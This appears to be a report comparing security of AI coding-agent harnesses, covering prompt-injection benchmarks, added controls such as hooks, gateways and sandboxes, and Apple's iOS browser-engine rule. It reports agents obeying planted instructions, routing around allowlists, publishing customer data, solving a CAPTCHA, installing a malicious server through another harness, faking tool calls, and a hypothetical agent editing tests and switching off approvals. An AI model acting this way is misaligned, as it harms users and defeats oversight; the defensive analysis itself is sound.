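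Six of the ten mechanisms limit what an agent can do. Network isolation blocks unapproved connections, path restrictions confine the agent to certain files, and read-only mode prevents lasting changes. A command allowlist permits only the commands on it, while a denylist blocks the commands on it. Tool permissions control which external tools the agent can call. Two other mechanisms deal with untrusted material. Project trust determines whether the harness loads the settings and instructions that come with a project, and prompt-injection filtering checks what the agent reads for planted instructions. Audit logging records actions for later review. The tenth, auto-approve, removes a protection by letting the agent act without asking.

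Two researchers and three AI models independently rated every mechanism in every harness. They confirmed that the mechanism existed in 205 of the 400 ratings, confirmed that it didn't in 83, and left 112 unresolved. Of the 205 confirmed mechanisms, 109 (53%) were off by default. That count includes auto-approve, which is safer when off. Excluding auto-approve, 83 of the 175 confirmed mechanisms (47%) were off by default.

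The raters could not resolve 53.1% of the ratings for closed products, compared with 15.9% for open ones. They couldn't establish whether any of the 13 closed harnesses filtered prompt injections. Customers can't rely on a protection that outsiders can't confirm, although an unresolved rating doesn't mean the protection is missing.

Zhu and colleagues classed Claude Code as open-source because they had its leaked source code, which let them confirm at least nine of its ten mechanisms. This suggests that some closed harnesses have more protection than their vendors document. Moving Claude Code to the closed group would lower that group's unresolved share only to about 50%.

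### What the controls prevent and what they cost

In the second part of the study, Zhu and colleagues switched individual mechanisms on and off in six harnesses: Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, GitHub Copilot and the independent gptme. They ran 2,500 trials on 23 coding tasks, all with GLM-5.2 as the agent's model. They left out audit logging, which doesn't stop an attack.

Each task contained traps. In one, the agent had to repair a job scheduler, but the maintenance notes included a false instruction to empty the job queue first. Automatic checks recorded which parts of the task the agent completed and which harmful effects occurred, so the percentages below are shares of checks, not of trials. Each mechanism had its own tasks, so the rows can't be ranked against one another.

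| Mechanism | Attack success, off | Attack success, on | Work completed, off | Work completed, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-approve | 29.2% | 95.6% | 77.1% | 95.4% |
| Network isolation | 57.1% | 0.8% | 90.9% | 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% | 0.8% | 69.8% | 35.8% |
| Command allowlist | 98.1% | 50.0% | 99.2% | 97.7% |
| Command denylist | 41.7% | 1.3% | 94.6% | 99.8% |
| Path restrictions | 95.0% | 46.9% | 81.6% | 81.9% |
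| Tool permissions | 82.2% | 54.2% | 73.3% | 73.9% |
| Project trust | 75.3% | 40.3% | 100% | 80.0% |
| Prompt-injection filter, gptme only | 26.7% | 23.3% | 85.0% | 83.1% |

Turning on auto-approve more than tripled the attack success rate, but the agent also completed more work. The size of the trade-off depended on the harness. With approvals required, Qwen Code blocked every attack but completed only 50.0% of the work, while Gemini CLI let 3.3% of attacks through and completed 94.6%. In Codex, 81.7% of attacks succeeded even with approvals required.

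These figures may not apply to human users, because a second AI model, Qwen3.8-27B, decided whether to approve each request. Since people approve most permission prompts, a tired user might well let more attacks through than the model did.

Network isolation stopped nearly every attack but reduced completed work by 24.5 percentage points. Almost all the lost work needed the network. In one task, the agent had to download a package, and installing it also sent data to the attacker, so blocking the connection prevented both the download and the leak. Read-only mode reduced completed work by 34 points, which is unsurprising because most of the tasks required the agent to change something.

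Command lists interfered much less with the agent's work. The allowlist reduced completed work by 1.5 points. The denylist increased it by 5.2 points because it blocked some attacks that would have spoiled the work, for instance by getting the agent to copy a signing key into a report. But the researchers designed both the attacks and the test settings, so a denylist written by someone who doesn't know what the attacker will try could do considerably worse.

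Allowlists also left gaps. In one trial, Qwen Code blocked the agent from running the attacker's program directly, but the agent then ran it through Python, which was on the allowlist.

A mechanism with the same name can also protect users in one harness and fail in another. Path restrictions cut attack success from 100% to zero in Codex but left it at 97.5% in Claude Code. This difference would not appear in a survey that records only whether a mechanism exists, or in the feature lists a customer might compare.

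### Everyday tasks in vendor and independent harnesses

Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) asked in *ShellBench* how much the harness matters when an agent does ordinary personal errands. They based 100 tasks on more than 10 million user requests, such as choosing a restaurant, replying to a clinic or sorting out freight charges. In November, they ran 12 models in two vendor harnesses, Claude Code and Codex, and three independent ones, Hermes, OpenClaw and Pi. They used the harnesses as shipped, with their default tools, and collected 53,100 runs.

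An AI judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, graded most of the results against criteria for correctness and safety. An agent could fail on safety by mentioning a private calendar entry to the clinic, or by recommending that the user pay a bill twice. In 15.7% of runs, the agent failed at least one safety criterion.

The researchers then compared the failure rates of 55 model-harness pairings. The choice of model explained 75.5% of the variation and the choice of harness 4.7%. The rest came from particular pairings and chance. Codex had the lowest average failure rate, 14.5%, and Claude Code the highest, 17.5%, with the three independent harnesses in between. Much of that gap came from runs where the agent produced no files. Without those runs, all five averages were between 14.3% and 14.7%.

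Anthropic's and OpenAI's own models show the same pattern. The table gives the share of runs that failed a safety criterion.

| Model | Codex | Claude Code | Hermes | OpenClaw | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.7% | 9.9% | 8.0% | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.2% | 11.0% | 8.3% | 10.0% | 8.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20.3% | 22.7% | 20.8% | 19.2% | 20.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 12.0% | 11.8% | 11.4% | 11.8% | 13.8% |
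| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14.7% | 17.4% | 16.3% | 15.6% | 16.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 16.7% | 15.9% | 17.2% | 16.7% | 17.6% |

Of the six models, only Sonnet 5.5 had its lowest failure rate in its own vendor's harness, and Opus 5.5 had its highest there. But no model's failure rate varied by more than 3.5 points across the harnesses. On tasks like these, users seem to lose little or no safety by moving from a vendor's harness to an independent one.

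Six of the authors are OpenClaw maintainers, and the lead author works for the OpenClaw Foundation. OpenClaw has a poor security record, so the project benefits from a finding that the harness hardly matters. However, the authors published the failure rate for every pairing of harness and model, and OpenClaw doesn't come out safest.

The grading is a more serious problem. When human reviewers checked a sample of the judge's safety decisions, they agreed with 81 of 84 passes but only 10 of 17 failures. Some criteria also measured thoroughness as much as safety. In the tasks chosen for public release, agents most often failed a criterion about making sure someone collected a child from school, and an answer that never mentioned the child failed it. A more capable model will do better on such criteria in any harness.

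For most tasks, the judge also examined the files an agent left behind rather than every step it took, so it could miss that an agent had read private records it had no reason to open. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) audited entire runs for this reason and found that most violations involved accessing resources or passing information between agents.

### Why planted attacks give a different answer

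ShellBench and HarnessRisk conflict less than they appear to. ShellBench's 4.7% measures how much harnesses differ across many models, while the fourfold gap in HarnessRisk comes from one model. Four models ran in all three of HarnessRisk's harnesses. For those models, ShellBench's calculation attributes about 66% of the variation in attack success to the model and 19% to the harness. This is a rough estimate because it uses only 12 pairings of model and harness. Still, the model mattered most in both studies, and the harness mattered more under attack.

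That makes sense, because a planted instruction tests whether an agent can tell its user's wishes from a stranger's. The harness can affect the outcome directly, since it labels the material and controls which actions need approval. It can do less to help an agent notice that a bill has already been paid.

A third experiment, *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), included both vendor harnesses and attacks. It used 212 coding tasks with a danger in either the user's request or the material the agent would find. Each task also had a harmless version, so that an agent too weak to do the work would not count as safe. The team tested 11 models in Codex, Claude Code, OpenCode, Pi and the minimal Mini-SWE-Agent. They ran each task four times and counted the attack as successful if any run caused harm, which makes their attack success rates look high compared with other studies'.

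Seven models ran in all five harnesses. Their average attack success rate was between 56.6% and 58.8% in four of the harnesses and 64.9% in Codex. Most of Codex's excess came from GLM-5.3, whose rate was 77.0% in Codex and 28.4% in Mini-SWE-Agent. The harness made a modest difference for most models but a much larger one for GLM-5.3, which was safest in Mini-SWE-Agent, a harness with almost no safety code.

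Feng and colleagues offer a possible explanation. Codex instructs the agent to "keep going until the query is completely resolved", while Mini-SWE-Agent and Pi don't. In one Codex run, a user asked the model Kimi K3 to let anyone download a company's support files. Kimi K3 recognised that this would expose customers' data and considered pausing, but it decided that Codex's settings didn't allow it to ask for confirmation, and published the files. In another run with the same instructions, it stopped. Two runs can't explain GLM-5.3's results, but they show how a harness's wording alone can make an agent less cautious.

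This experiment is also limited as a test of vendors' protections, because the researchers turned off Claude Code's permission checks and Codex's approvals and built-in sandbox so that the agents could work without interruption. They therefore compared the harnesses' instructions and tools without the checks that vendors cite as a reason to keep their software in place. The HarnessSecurity-Bench trials suggest that those checks can change the result far more than switching harnesses does.

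*HarnessSafe* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also used the most permissive settings, but tested delayed attacks. In its 328 cases, a harmful instruction enters the agent's memory, a skill or a shared file, and takes effect during a later, harmless task. With GPT-5.6-Sol, 4.0% of attacks succeeded in Codex and 16.9% in Claude Code. On a 100-point scale that rewards stopping an attack early, the model scored 62.3 in Codex and 39.4 in Claude Code.

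Part of this gap may reflect poor compatibility between Claude Code and OpenAI's models, which would weaken it as evidence for keeping a model in its vendor's harness. Feng and colleagues refused to run GPT models in Claude Code because it discards the hidden reasoning that those models carry from one step to the next, and the same thing may have happened in HarnessSafe. In OpenClaw, attacks on GPT-5.6-Sol succeeded 5.2% of the time, close to the Codex figure, although OpenClaw could not run every case.

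V³AST-Bench gives a fairer comparison between vendor and independent harnesses, and its results are mixed. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded least often in Claude Code, on 20.9% of tasks, compared with 23.7% to 28.7% in the other harnesses. The older Opus 4.6 did slightly better in OpenCode than in Claude Code. Attacks on both OpenAI models succeeded most often in Codex. For GPT-5.6-Sol, the rate was 63.6% in Codex, 56.5% in OpenCode and 57.4% in Pi.

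### Whether models work best in their vendors' harnesses

Vendors also argue that a model performs best in the software they built and tested for it. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this by running five models in four harnesses that accept any model, plus Claude in Claude Code and GPT in Codex. It ran each pairing on three sets of tasks: TUA-Bench (general work in a terminal), ALE-CLI (professional workflows) and Terminal-Bench 4 (hard command-line problems), for 66 configurations in all.

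| Tasks | Model | Score in vendor's harness | Best score elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| TUA-Bench | Claude Opus 5 | 68.9% in Claude Code | 65.4% in openJiuwen |
| TUA-Bench | GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% in Codex | 66.4% in openJiuwen |
| ALE-CLI | Claude Opus 5 | 54.3% in Claude Code | 53.1% in OpenHands |
| ALE-CLI | GPT-6 Astra | 56.3% in Codex | 58.5% in Pi |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | Claude Opus 5 | 49.2% in Claude Code | 57.1% in OpenHands |
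| Terminal-Bench 4 | GPT-6 Astra | 55.6% in Codex | 60.3% in Pi |

Claude Code was the best harness for Claude on two of the three benchmarks, while Codex was never the best for GPT. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the vendors, because each vendor's harness is compared with the highest of four other scores, and one of those could be ahead by luck alone. The researchers counted only one run per task. On Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Code trailed the best other harness by five tasks out of 63, and Codex trailed by three.

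Choosing the wrong independent harness can lower a model's score much more. Claude solved only 30.2% of the Terminal-Bench 4 tasks in Pi, the same harness in which GPT did best. Li and colleagues traced some of these differences to simple design choices. For example, Pi sets no default time limit on shell commands. GPT usually sets its own, but a model that sets none can wait forever on a stalled command.

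A harness can also raise an agent's score by making it less cautious. In one task, GPT-6 Astra met a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated programs, and asked the user to complete it. In Pi and DeepSeek's harness, the run ended there, as many users would prefer, and scored zero. openJiuwen automatically prompted the model to continue, and the model then installed speech-recognition software, solved the audio version of the CAPTCHA and received full marks.

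Other evidence doesn't show a consistent advantage for vendors' harnesses either. Of the six OpenAI and Anthropic models in ShellBench, only GPT-6 Luna and Sonnet 5.5 completed the most tasks in their own vendor's harness. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 52,168 runs and found that the ranking of harnesses changed with the model and the type of task. OpenCode did best overall, but the study didn't test any model both inside and outside its own vendor's harness.

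### The missing comparison

No study has yet attacked a current Claude or GPT model in both its vendor's harness and several independent ones, with each harness set up as people normally use it. ShellBench tested the right products with their default tools but included hardly any attacks. V³AST-Bench included attacks but disabled the vendors' checks. Zhu and colleagues enabled checks but tested only GLM-5.2, so they couldn't measure what Anthropic or OpenAI gains by training a model and building its harness together.

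Researchers also haven't measured how much protection comes from the vendors' servers, or whether that protection weakens when requests come from another harness. None of these experiments isolates the effect of Claude Code's auto-mode classifier. Zhu and colleagues didn't run any of the 13 products they classed as closed, including Antigravity and Cursor, because graphical programs are hard to test automatically. No team tested the approval prompts with real users, though approvals made one of the largest differences in any of these studies.

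The experiments also do not cover a harness that a security team has strengthened. Zhu and colleagues came closest by adding one restriction at a time, and a denylist or a path restriction often blocked attacks with few drawbacks. An organisation could combine several of these controls, but it would have to test them with its own model and harness, because the same path restriction that stopped every attack in Codex stopped none in Claude Code.

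## Adding controls to a vendor's harness without replacing it

A company that wants stricter rules than a vendor's defaults can often keep the vendor's harness and add its own controls. Some controls are settings in the harness, so they depend on the vendor's software to apply them. Others run outside the harness, which can't switch them off. Most of the examples here come from Claude Code because it has detailed documentation, but Google's terms also allow extensions to an unmodified Antigravity. Codex has its own policy file, and *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml*, a page by the security vendor PromptArmor, covers both Claude Code and Codex.

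### Managed settings

Managed settings are rules that an organisation deploys to its employees' machines, where they override the employees' own settings. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* includes an example that stops Claude Code from reading `.env`, disables the mode that skips approvals, and makes it ignore any permission rules the administrator didn't write. Administrators can install the settings as a file with device-management software or publish them in Anthropic's online console, from which Claude Code fetches them at startup and every hour.

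Claude Code enforces these rules itself, so a bug or a design decision by Anthropic can defeat them. For example, Adversa's long command made Claude Code ask for approval instead of blocking a prohibited action.

Employees can also get around the rules a company publishes in the console. Anthropic's *Configure server-managed settings* calls these rules "a client-side control, not a security boundary". On a machine the company doesn't manage, an employee can avoid them without administrator rights by running a modified copy of Claude Code, signing in with another organisation's account or choosing a different model provider. If the first attempt to fetch the rules fails, Claude Code starts without them by default, though administrators can make it refuse to start instead. Rules installed on the device are harder to avoid, because the operating system can stop ordinary users from editing them.

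Administrators can also weaken their own policy by accident. When a machine has rules from both the console and a local file, Claude Code by default uses the console's rules and ignores most of the file without warning. A security team that publishes one new rule in the console could switch off a much stricter policy already on the machine. Since version 2.1.242, administrators have been able to set Claude Code to combine both sets of rules.

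### Hooks

A hook is more flexible than a fixed rule because it can run any program the company writes. Before a tool call, Claude Code sends the hook the tool's name and input. The hook can block the call and give the model a reason, or leave the decision to the normal permission checks. Hooks that run after an action can log it or test the result, but they can't prevent the action.

Employees can't use their own settings to turn off hooks that an administrator has deployed, according to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*. But the hooks work only if Claude Code runs them and applies their results, so the vendor's software could still bypass them.

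By default, most hook failures also let the action continue. If someone mistypes the path to the hook's program, the hook never runs and only the normal permission checks apply. The same happens if the program exceeds its time limit, which is ten minutes for most hooks. An ordinary error code doesn't block the call either, because Claude Code reserves a different code for blocking. Since version 2.1.295, administrators have been able to set a hook to block the action if the hook fails. Anthropic describes the filter that selects which commands trigger a hook as "best-effort" and recommends permission rules for firm prohibitions.

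### Tool gateways and outer sandboxes

A tool gateway is a server that holds the real credential for a service and forwards only the requests it approves. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes one for GitHub. The agent works in a sandbox with a limited credential that only the gateway accepts. When the agent tries to upload code, the gateway checks the request, for instance that it goes to the permitted branch. If the request passes, the gateway attaches the real credential and forwards the request to GitHub.

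Whoever runs the gateway enforces the rule. The harness never holds the real token, so it can't bypass the rule. This protection fails if the agent can find another credential, such as a developer's personal GitHub token on the same machine.

An outer sandbox, such as a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime, encloses the whole harness, including the hooks and connected tool servers that Claude Code's built-in sandbox doesn't cover. The operating system or the virtual machine enforces the limits, so Claude Code can't remove them from inside.

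The company still has to stop employees from starting Claude Code outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* calls a shared development container "a convention rather than an enforcement boundary" and suggests using device management to control where people can install the program. Administrators also need to protect Claude Code's configuration files. An agent that can write to them could add a hook that runs without a sandbox the next time someone starts Claude Code normally.

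### A test of ready-made controls

In *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering*, Gore (2026) tested whether a security team could add existing controls to a harness and distribute them to developers with no security training. The July study ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.5, and Pi on one Mac, with each set to allow every action.

Gore tried four controls: a filter for malicious content, a scanner for skills, a rule against deleting files, and an operating-system sandbox. The 23 tests included summarising a PDF with a planted instruction, installing a malicious skill, and writing to a prohibited folder. A pass earned one point, and a mixed result, such as reading a planted instruction without obeying it, earned half a point.

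For Pi, Gore packaged the controls as SHarD, which developers can install with one command. SHarD adds extensions and configuration files but leaves Pi's core code unchanged. It doesn't include the content filter, which had failed in the other two harnesses.

| Control tested | Tests | Claude Code, before and after | Codex, before and after | Pi, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content filter | 9 | 66.7%, 66.7% | 61.1%, 61.1% | 37.5%, 44.4% (no filter added) |
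| Skill scanner | 6 | 58.3%, 100% | 16.7%, 75.0% | 58.3%, 100% |
| Rule against deletion | 2 | 50.0%, 100% | 50.0%, 50.0% | 50.0%, 100% |
| Sandbox | 6 | 58.3%, 100% | 50.0%, 83.3% | 66.7%, 100% |
| All tests | 23 | 60.9%, 87.0% | 45.7%, 69.6% | 52.3%, 78.3% |

Gore judged the scanner, the deletion rule and the sandbox suitable for distribution because a team can write each one as a file and apply it close to where the agent acts. The content filter responded in only one of its nine tests, and it wrongly classified the skill scanner as an attack.

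These scores show that the controls can work, but not how well they would resist a capable attacker. One of the two deletion tests only checked that the agent could still write a file, so the perfect score depends on a single refusal. To pass the skill tests, the agent had to run the scanner, so part of the improvement was built into the scoring. The scanner was also slow, taking about two to eight minutes, while an unprotected agent needed at most 30 seconds. Gore acknowledges that an agent could evade SHarD's deletion rule by deleting files without the shell tool. The sandbox doesn't have this gap, because the operating system's kernel enforces the sandbox's limits.

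Claude Code did as well as SHarD on the 14 tests of the three suitable controls, so a company using Claude Code would not have improved its results on those tests by moving to Pi. Codex scored 75%, partly because the sandbox's filter for internet domains conflicted with Codex's built-in network proxy, and Gore couldn't get the two to run together. A company with this problem could modify Codex, which its licence allows, or filter the traffic elsewhere on its network.

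One unplanned result is a good argument for an outer sandbox. Gore asked the agent in unmodified Pi to install a malicious tool server. Pi doesn't support tool servers, but the agent searched the disk, found a copy of Claude Code and installed the server there.

### Controlling a harness from an editor

A company might also want to add its rules to the editor where developers use the agent. The Agent Client Protocol lets an editor or another program start a harness, send it requests and display its work. In the protocol's terminology, the harness is the "agent" and the editor is the "client".

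This gives developers a different interface, but the harness keeps most of the control. According to Agent Client Protocol's *Tool calls*, the harness runs the tools itself and "MAY request permission" before doing so. The editor can show any such request to the user or answer it automatically. When a user chooses "always allow", the harness stores that decision and determines how widely it applies.

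A company could therefore set its editor to refuse every request to run an upload program, and the protocol requires the harness to comply. But the editor can only refuse actions for which the harness requests permission. If the harness's own rules allow an upload, the editor may only receive a report that it is under way. Weakening oversight is easier, because an editor can approve every request without showing it to anyone.

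### A standard description of the harness

A company that combines several of these controls needs to know which ones were active when something went wrong. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, propose a standard record that would work for any harness. It would name the model and describe eight parts of the harness:

- how it plans and sequences work
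- what context and memory the model receives
- which tools it offers
- its standing instructions
- its sandbox
- its permission rules
- how it checks and logs results
- how it handles retries, time limits and interruptions

The vendor would publish this description with each release and list the parts that may change. A record of each run would add the starting configuration, any important changes and the final state. For every change, it would include the old and new values, who requested it and who authorised it.

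Gertler and colleagues give the example of an agent that edits a test so that unfinished work passes, lets a new tool write files, and then turns off the approval requirement for that tool. Each step might look minor, but an auditor could see their combined effect from the record. The auditor would compare what the company declared, what the log contains and what someone outside the harness observed. If approvals were off but the log showed no such change, either the log was incomplete or someone had tampered with it. Claude Code doesn't yet produce these run records, although someone could partly reconstruct them from its existing logs.

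The description can't prove that the running code matches it. A harness that writes its own record can leave things out, and so can an agent with enough access to change the harness. Storing the log beyond the agent's reach prevents later editing, but the log could still be incomplete or show commands other than the ones that ran. Gertler and colleagues cite an investigation of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, in which agents shared techniques for faking tool calls. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated were false in places, though only on a small scale.

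A description of the release would also not have shown when xAI's server switched off Grok Build's uploads. A record of each run could have shown the change, but someone would still have had to check it against the program's actual traffic.

### Forbidding uploads outside the company's network

Suppose a company uses Claude Code and wants to stop agents from uploading anything outside its own network.

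The easiest control to write is a hook that searches shell commands for upload programs and outside addresses. It would catch an obvious upload, but if the agent put the same upload in a Python script, the hook would receive only the command that starts the script. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) reports that rules based on text patterns blocked 43.9% of the attacks in its tests. The paper promotes its own design, and not all the attacks were uploads, but researchers found the same weakness in OpenClaw's command policy.

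An outbound gateway accepts only approved destinations, so it doesn't need to interpret the command. It must still decrypt traffic to broad sites such as GitHub, as in the password-file example. Anthropic warns that a filter that relies on the destination name a program gives can miss domain fronting, which hides the real destination behind an approved name.

An outer sandbox can apply the same list of destinations on the developer's machine, even when the laptop is away from the office. It can also hide files that the agent doesn't need. The company would have to choose the list carefully, because network isolation also blocked useful work in the HarnessSecurity-Bench trials.

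If the company relies on Claude Code's built-in sandbox instead, its administrators should disable two default behaviours. Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox if the sandbox can't start, and it can ask the user for permission to retry a blocked command outside the sandbox.

| | Hook | Outbound gateway | Outer sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who enforces it | Claude Code | The company's network | The operating system or virtual machine |
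| Could Claude Code ignore it? | Yes | No, if there is no other route | No |
| Upload hidden in a script | Usually gets through | Blocked | Blocked |
| Upload to a stranger's account on an approved site | Gets through unless the command reveals it | Blocked only if the gateway inspects the contents | Gets through without an inspecting proxy |
| Upload from a different harness | Gets through | Blocked | Blocked only if that harness is also inside |

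The gateway and the outer sandbox together would enforce most of the rule without changing Claude Code, but neither can enforce it completely while the model runs on someone else's servers. Docker warns that limiting the list of allowed network addresses to those for software packages would cut a coding agent off from its own model, so the company has to add the model's address. Everything the agent reads can then leave the network through that connection. Replacing Claude Code with Pi wouldn't help unless the company also switched to a model on its own servers.

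The company would probably need to modify or replace the harness to enforce a rule that depends on where information came from. For example, it might want agents to send ordinary text to a supplier but never anything derived from customer records. Hooks could roughly enforce this by blocking all outside connections once the agent has opened a customer file, but when Hegelich and colleagues tested a similarly blunt rule, it rejected 83.3% of harmless workflows.

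Their own design labels information by how trustworthy and sensitive it is, and keeps the labels attached as the information moves between tools and agents. It stopped all 12 multi-step attacks in their test and allowed all 12 harmless workflows, while a policy that checked each action separately missed four attacks. The test was small and the researchers wrote it themselves. But a gateway that receives only the final message can't reliably detect whether the agent derived it from a customer record. The harness has to track that while it assembles the model's context and passes results from one tool to the next.

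## Apple's rule on browser engines

A company that needs to change the harness itself, and not just add controls around it, depends on the vendor's permission. The vendor could forbid all replacements, accept any of them, or approve only those that meet security conditions. Apple has tried conditional approval with iPhone browsers. It used to require all of them to use its own browser engine. Since 2024 it has accepted other engines in the EU, with conditions, but by late November 2026 nobody had released an iPhone browser that used one.

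### What changes when an iPhone user switches browsers

A browser engine is the software that reads a web page's code, runs the programs in it and draws the result on the screen. Apple makes WebKit, Mozilla makes Gecko for Firefox, and Google makes Blink for Chrome. The rest of a browser is mostly the interface, bookmarks, settings and extra features.

On iPhones and iPads, Safari, Chrome and Firefox all use Apple's WebKit engine, as the news site anoni.net explains in *Conditions and disputes over alternative browser engines on iOS in the EU* (2026). Apple's App Store rules require WebKit in any app that browses the web, with exceptions only for the EU and Japan. Apple has no such rule for Macs, where Firefox uses its own engine, Gecko.

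Suppose a criminal finds a flaw in how WebKit decodes images and puts a malicious image on a web page. On an iPhone, the criminal can use it to attack people browsing with Firefox as well as Safari. Mozilla can't fix the flaw, and users can't avoid it by choosing another browser. On a Mac, they could switch to Firefox until Apple fixed WebKit.

The rule also keeps some protections off the iPhone. Tor Browser, which helps people browse anonymously, uses the Gecko engine and has no iPhone version. According to *Apple's conditions for other iOS browser engines in the EU* (2026), iPhone users can install Onion Browser instead, but WebKit gives Onion Browser's developers little control over fingerprinting, a way of recognising visitors by details of their device and browser.

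### The security argument

Apple's *Using alternative browser engines in the European Union* explains why the company is cautious. Engines constantly handle content from strangers and can have access to sensitive data, which makes them "one of the most common attack vectors for bad actors." If every browser uses the same engine, one fix from Apple protects them all, and users don't have to rely on a small browser company to keep up with new attacks.

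A fast engine also needs powerful features of the operating system, such as just-in-time compilation, which turns a page's program into machine code while the page is open. An attacker can do more with hijacked software if it can create and run new machine code, so Apple reserves this feature for developers it has authorised. When Apple (2024) announced its plans to comply with EU law, its executive Phil Schiller warned of "unavoidable increased privacy and security threats".

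Critics reply that with a single engine, one flaw exposes every browser on the phone, and everyone has to wait for Apple to fix it. Browser makers can't compete by building a safer engine or fixing flaws sooner. Open Web Advocacy, a non-profit that campaigns for browser competition, adds that Apple has never published a detailed technical justification for many of its restrictions. The group's *Apple’s Browser Engine Ban Persists, Even Under the DMA* also quotes the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) on Apple's financial interest in the rule. Google pays Apple to be Safari's default search engine, and the CMA found that the WebKit rule makes it harder for other browsers to stand out from Safari. The rule also limits web apps, which compete with apps from Apple's store.

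Open Web Advocacy puts Google's payments to Apple at $20 billion a year and estimates that each percentage point of browser share Safari loses would cost Apple $200 million. This rough estimate assumes that the payments fall in proportion to Safari's share. Apple's financial interest is a good reason to ask for evidence for its security argument, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

Apple's EU conditions include no figures on how often attackers exploit each engine or how quickly each company fixes its flaws. Engines can't be compared directly on the iPhone while WebKit is the only one there. Counts of published flaws wouldn't show which engine is safer either, for the same reason that OpenClaw's hundreds of advisories don't prove it is less secure than a closed product.

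The best-known recent test measured the speed of a research prototype of Microsoft's Edge browser that used Chromium, Google's open-source browser code, on iOS. Microsoft's Kyle Pflug published the results in June 2026. TechNews' *脫離 WebKit 的 iPhone 瀏覽器有望大幅提速？* (2026) reports that Microsoft built the prototype with what Apple had introduced to comply with EU law. Saleem's *Apple Tried To Lock Down Browsers On iOS Via Safari's WebKit Engine* (2026) reports that it beat Safari by 28.6% on the Speedometer 3.1 benchmark. The test shows that another engine can run well on an iPhone, but not whether it would be as safe.

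Without better data, it's hard to tell whether a second browser engine would make users more or less secure. It would limit the number of people exposed to each flaw and let them switch browsers while they waited for a fix. But other apps on the phone would still use WebKit to show web pages, so attackers could look for flaws in two engines instead of one.

Some web developers also defend the rule because they fear that Chromium would otherwise take over the iPhone and leave the web with one dominant engine. *Apple Is Not Defending Browser Engine Choice* (2022) answers that websites can already urge iPhone users to install another browser. If users abandoned WebKit only once they had a real choice of engine, it would probably be because WebKit was worse.

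### What EU law requires and what Apple asks for

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets rules for very large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. Article 5(7) prohibits a gatekeeper from requiring other businesses to use its browser engine. According to the act's preamble, a company that imposes its engine can determine what competing browsers can do.

Two other articles limit how gatekeepers can comply. Article 8(1) requires a gatekeeper's measures to be "effective in achieving the objectives" of the law. Article 13(4) prohibits gatekeepers from undermining their obligations through contracts, technical restrictions or interface design. Apple had to comply from 7 March 2024.

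Apple now grants a special permission, called an entitlement, to browser developers who accept its conditions.

| Subject | What Apple requires of a browser with its own engine |
|---|---|
| Distribution | Offer the app only in the EU |
| Compatibility | Pass 90% of one standard set of web tests and 80% of another, even without just-in-time compilation |
| Design | Use memory-safe languages or features for code that handles web content, and separate processes to contain an attack |
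| Repairs | Fix flaws that attackers are exploiting promptly, for example within 30 days for the simplest kinds |
| Disclosure | Publish a way to report flaws and a list of the reported flaws fixed in each version |
| Privacy | Block cookies that track people across sites by default, and get permission before syncing data with another app |
| Web features | Remove a feature at Apple's request if it creates a vulnerability |

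Most of these are sensible precautions. Memory-safe languages prevent programs from reading or writing outside the memory they should use. Apple also accepts safety features in older languages such as C++, so it doesn't require a complete rewrite. The 30-day repair deadline isn't especially strict, because it gives criminals a long time to exploit a known flaw. Apple's page doesn't state a deadline for WebKit.

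Apple has a separate entitlement for apps that show web pages but aren't browsers, such as a news app that opens links. Developers of these apps must submit an update within 15 days of a new engine version.

### Japan and the UK

Japan's Mobile Software Competition Act also prohibits the largest providers from blocking other engines, except for justified reasons such as security and privacy. According to Open Web Advocacy's reading of the official guidelines, quoted in the blog post *Japan*, providers must also avoid practices that make other engines "impractical or commercially unviable."

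Apple opened the iPhone to other engines in Japan with iOS 26.2 in December 2025. The conditions are almost the same as in the EU, but the change doesn't cover iPads. Apple's *Using alternative browser engines in Japan* also requires a protection called Memory Integrity Enforcement, and it allows only a "browser engine steward", an organisation with primary responsibility for a distinct engine, to put an engine inside an app that isn't a browser. Mozilla would presumably qualify with Gecko, while a company that maintains a modified copy of Chromium probably wouldn't. The restriction favours organisations that can fix a flaw at its source, but it excludes a company that has made someone else's engine safer.

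The UK has not yet ordered Apple to change the rule. In October 2025, the CMA, the UK's competition regulator, gave Apple's mobile platform "strategic market status", which lets the CMA impose specific requirements on the company. As of 22 November 2026, the CMA's work plan listed removing the WebKit rule among its expected next steps but gave no date, according to *iOS 瀏覽器引擎在歐盟與日本的開放條件與爭議* (2026).

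### Why nobody has released another engine

On 20 November 2026, Mozilla wrote that no developer had launched a browser with its own engine on iOS. That included Japan, where Apple's conditions had been in place for almost a year.

Mozilla can't move its current users to Gecko with an update. It would have to publish a second Firefox app, and each user would need to install it and transfer their bookmarks, passwords and history. Mozilla expects many people to give up. GeekRadar's *Why choosing Firefox on an iPhone still gets you Apple’s browser engine* (2026) points out that new users could get the second app directly from the screen where EU users choose a browser. But Mozilla's existing users, who all still use WebKit, matter to it too. 凤凰网's *5.5万家欧盟企业联名施压苹果* (2026) reports that, according to Mozilla, daily use of Firefox on iOS has doubled since changes to that screen.

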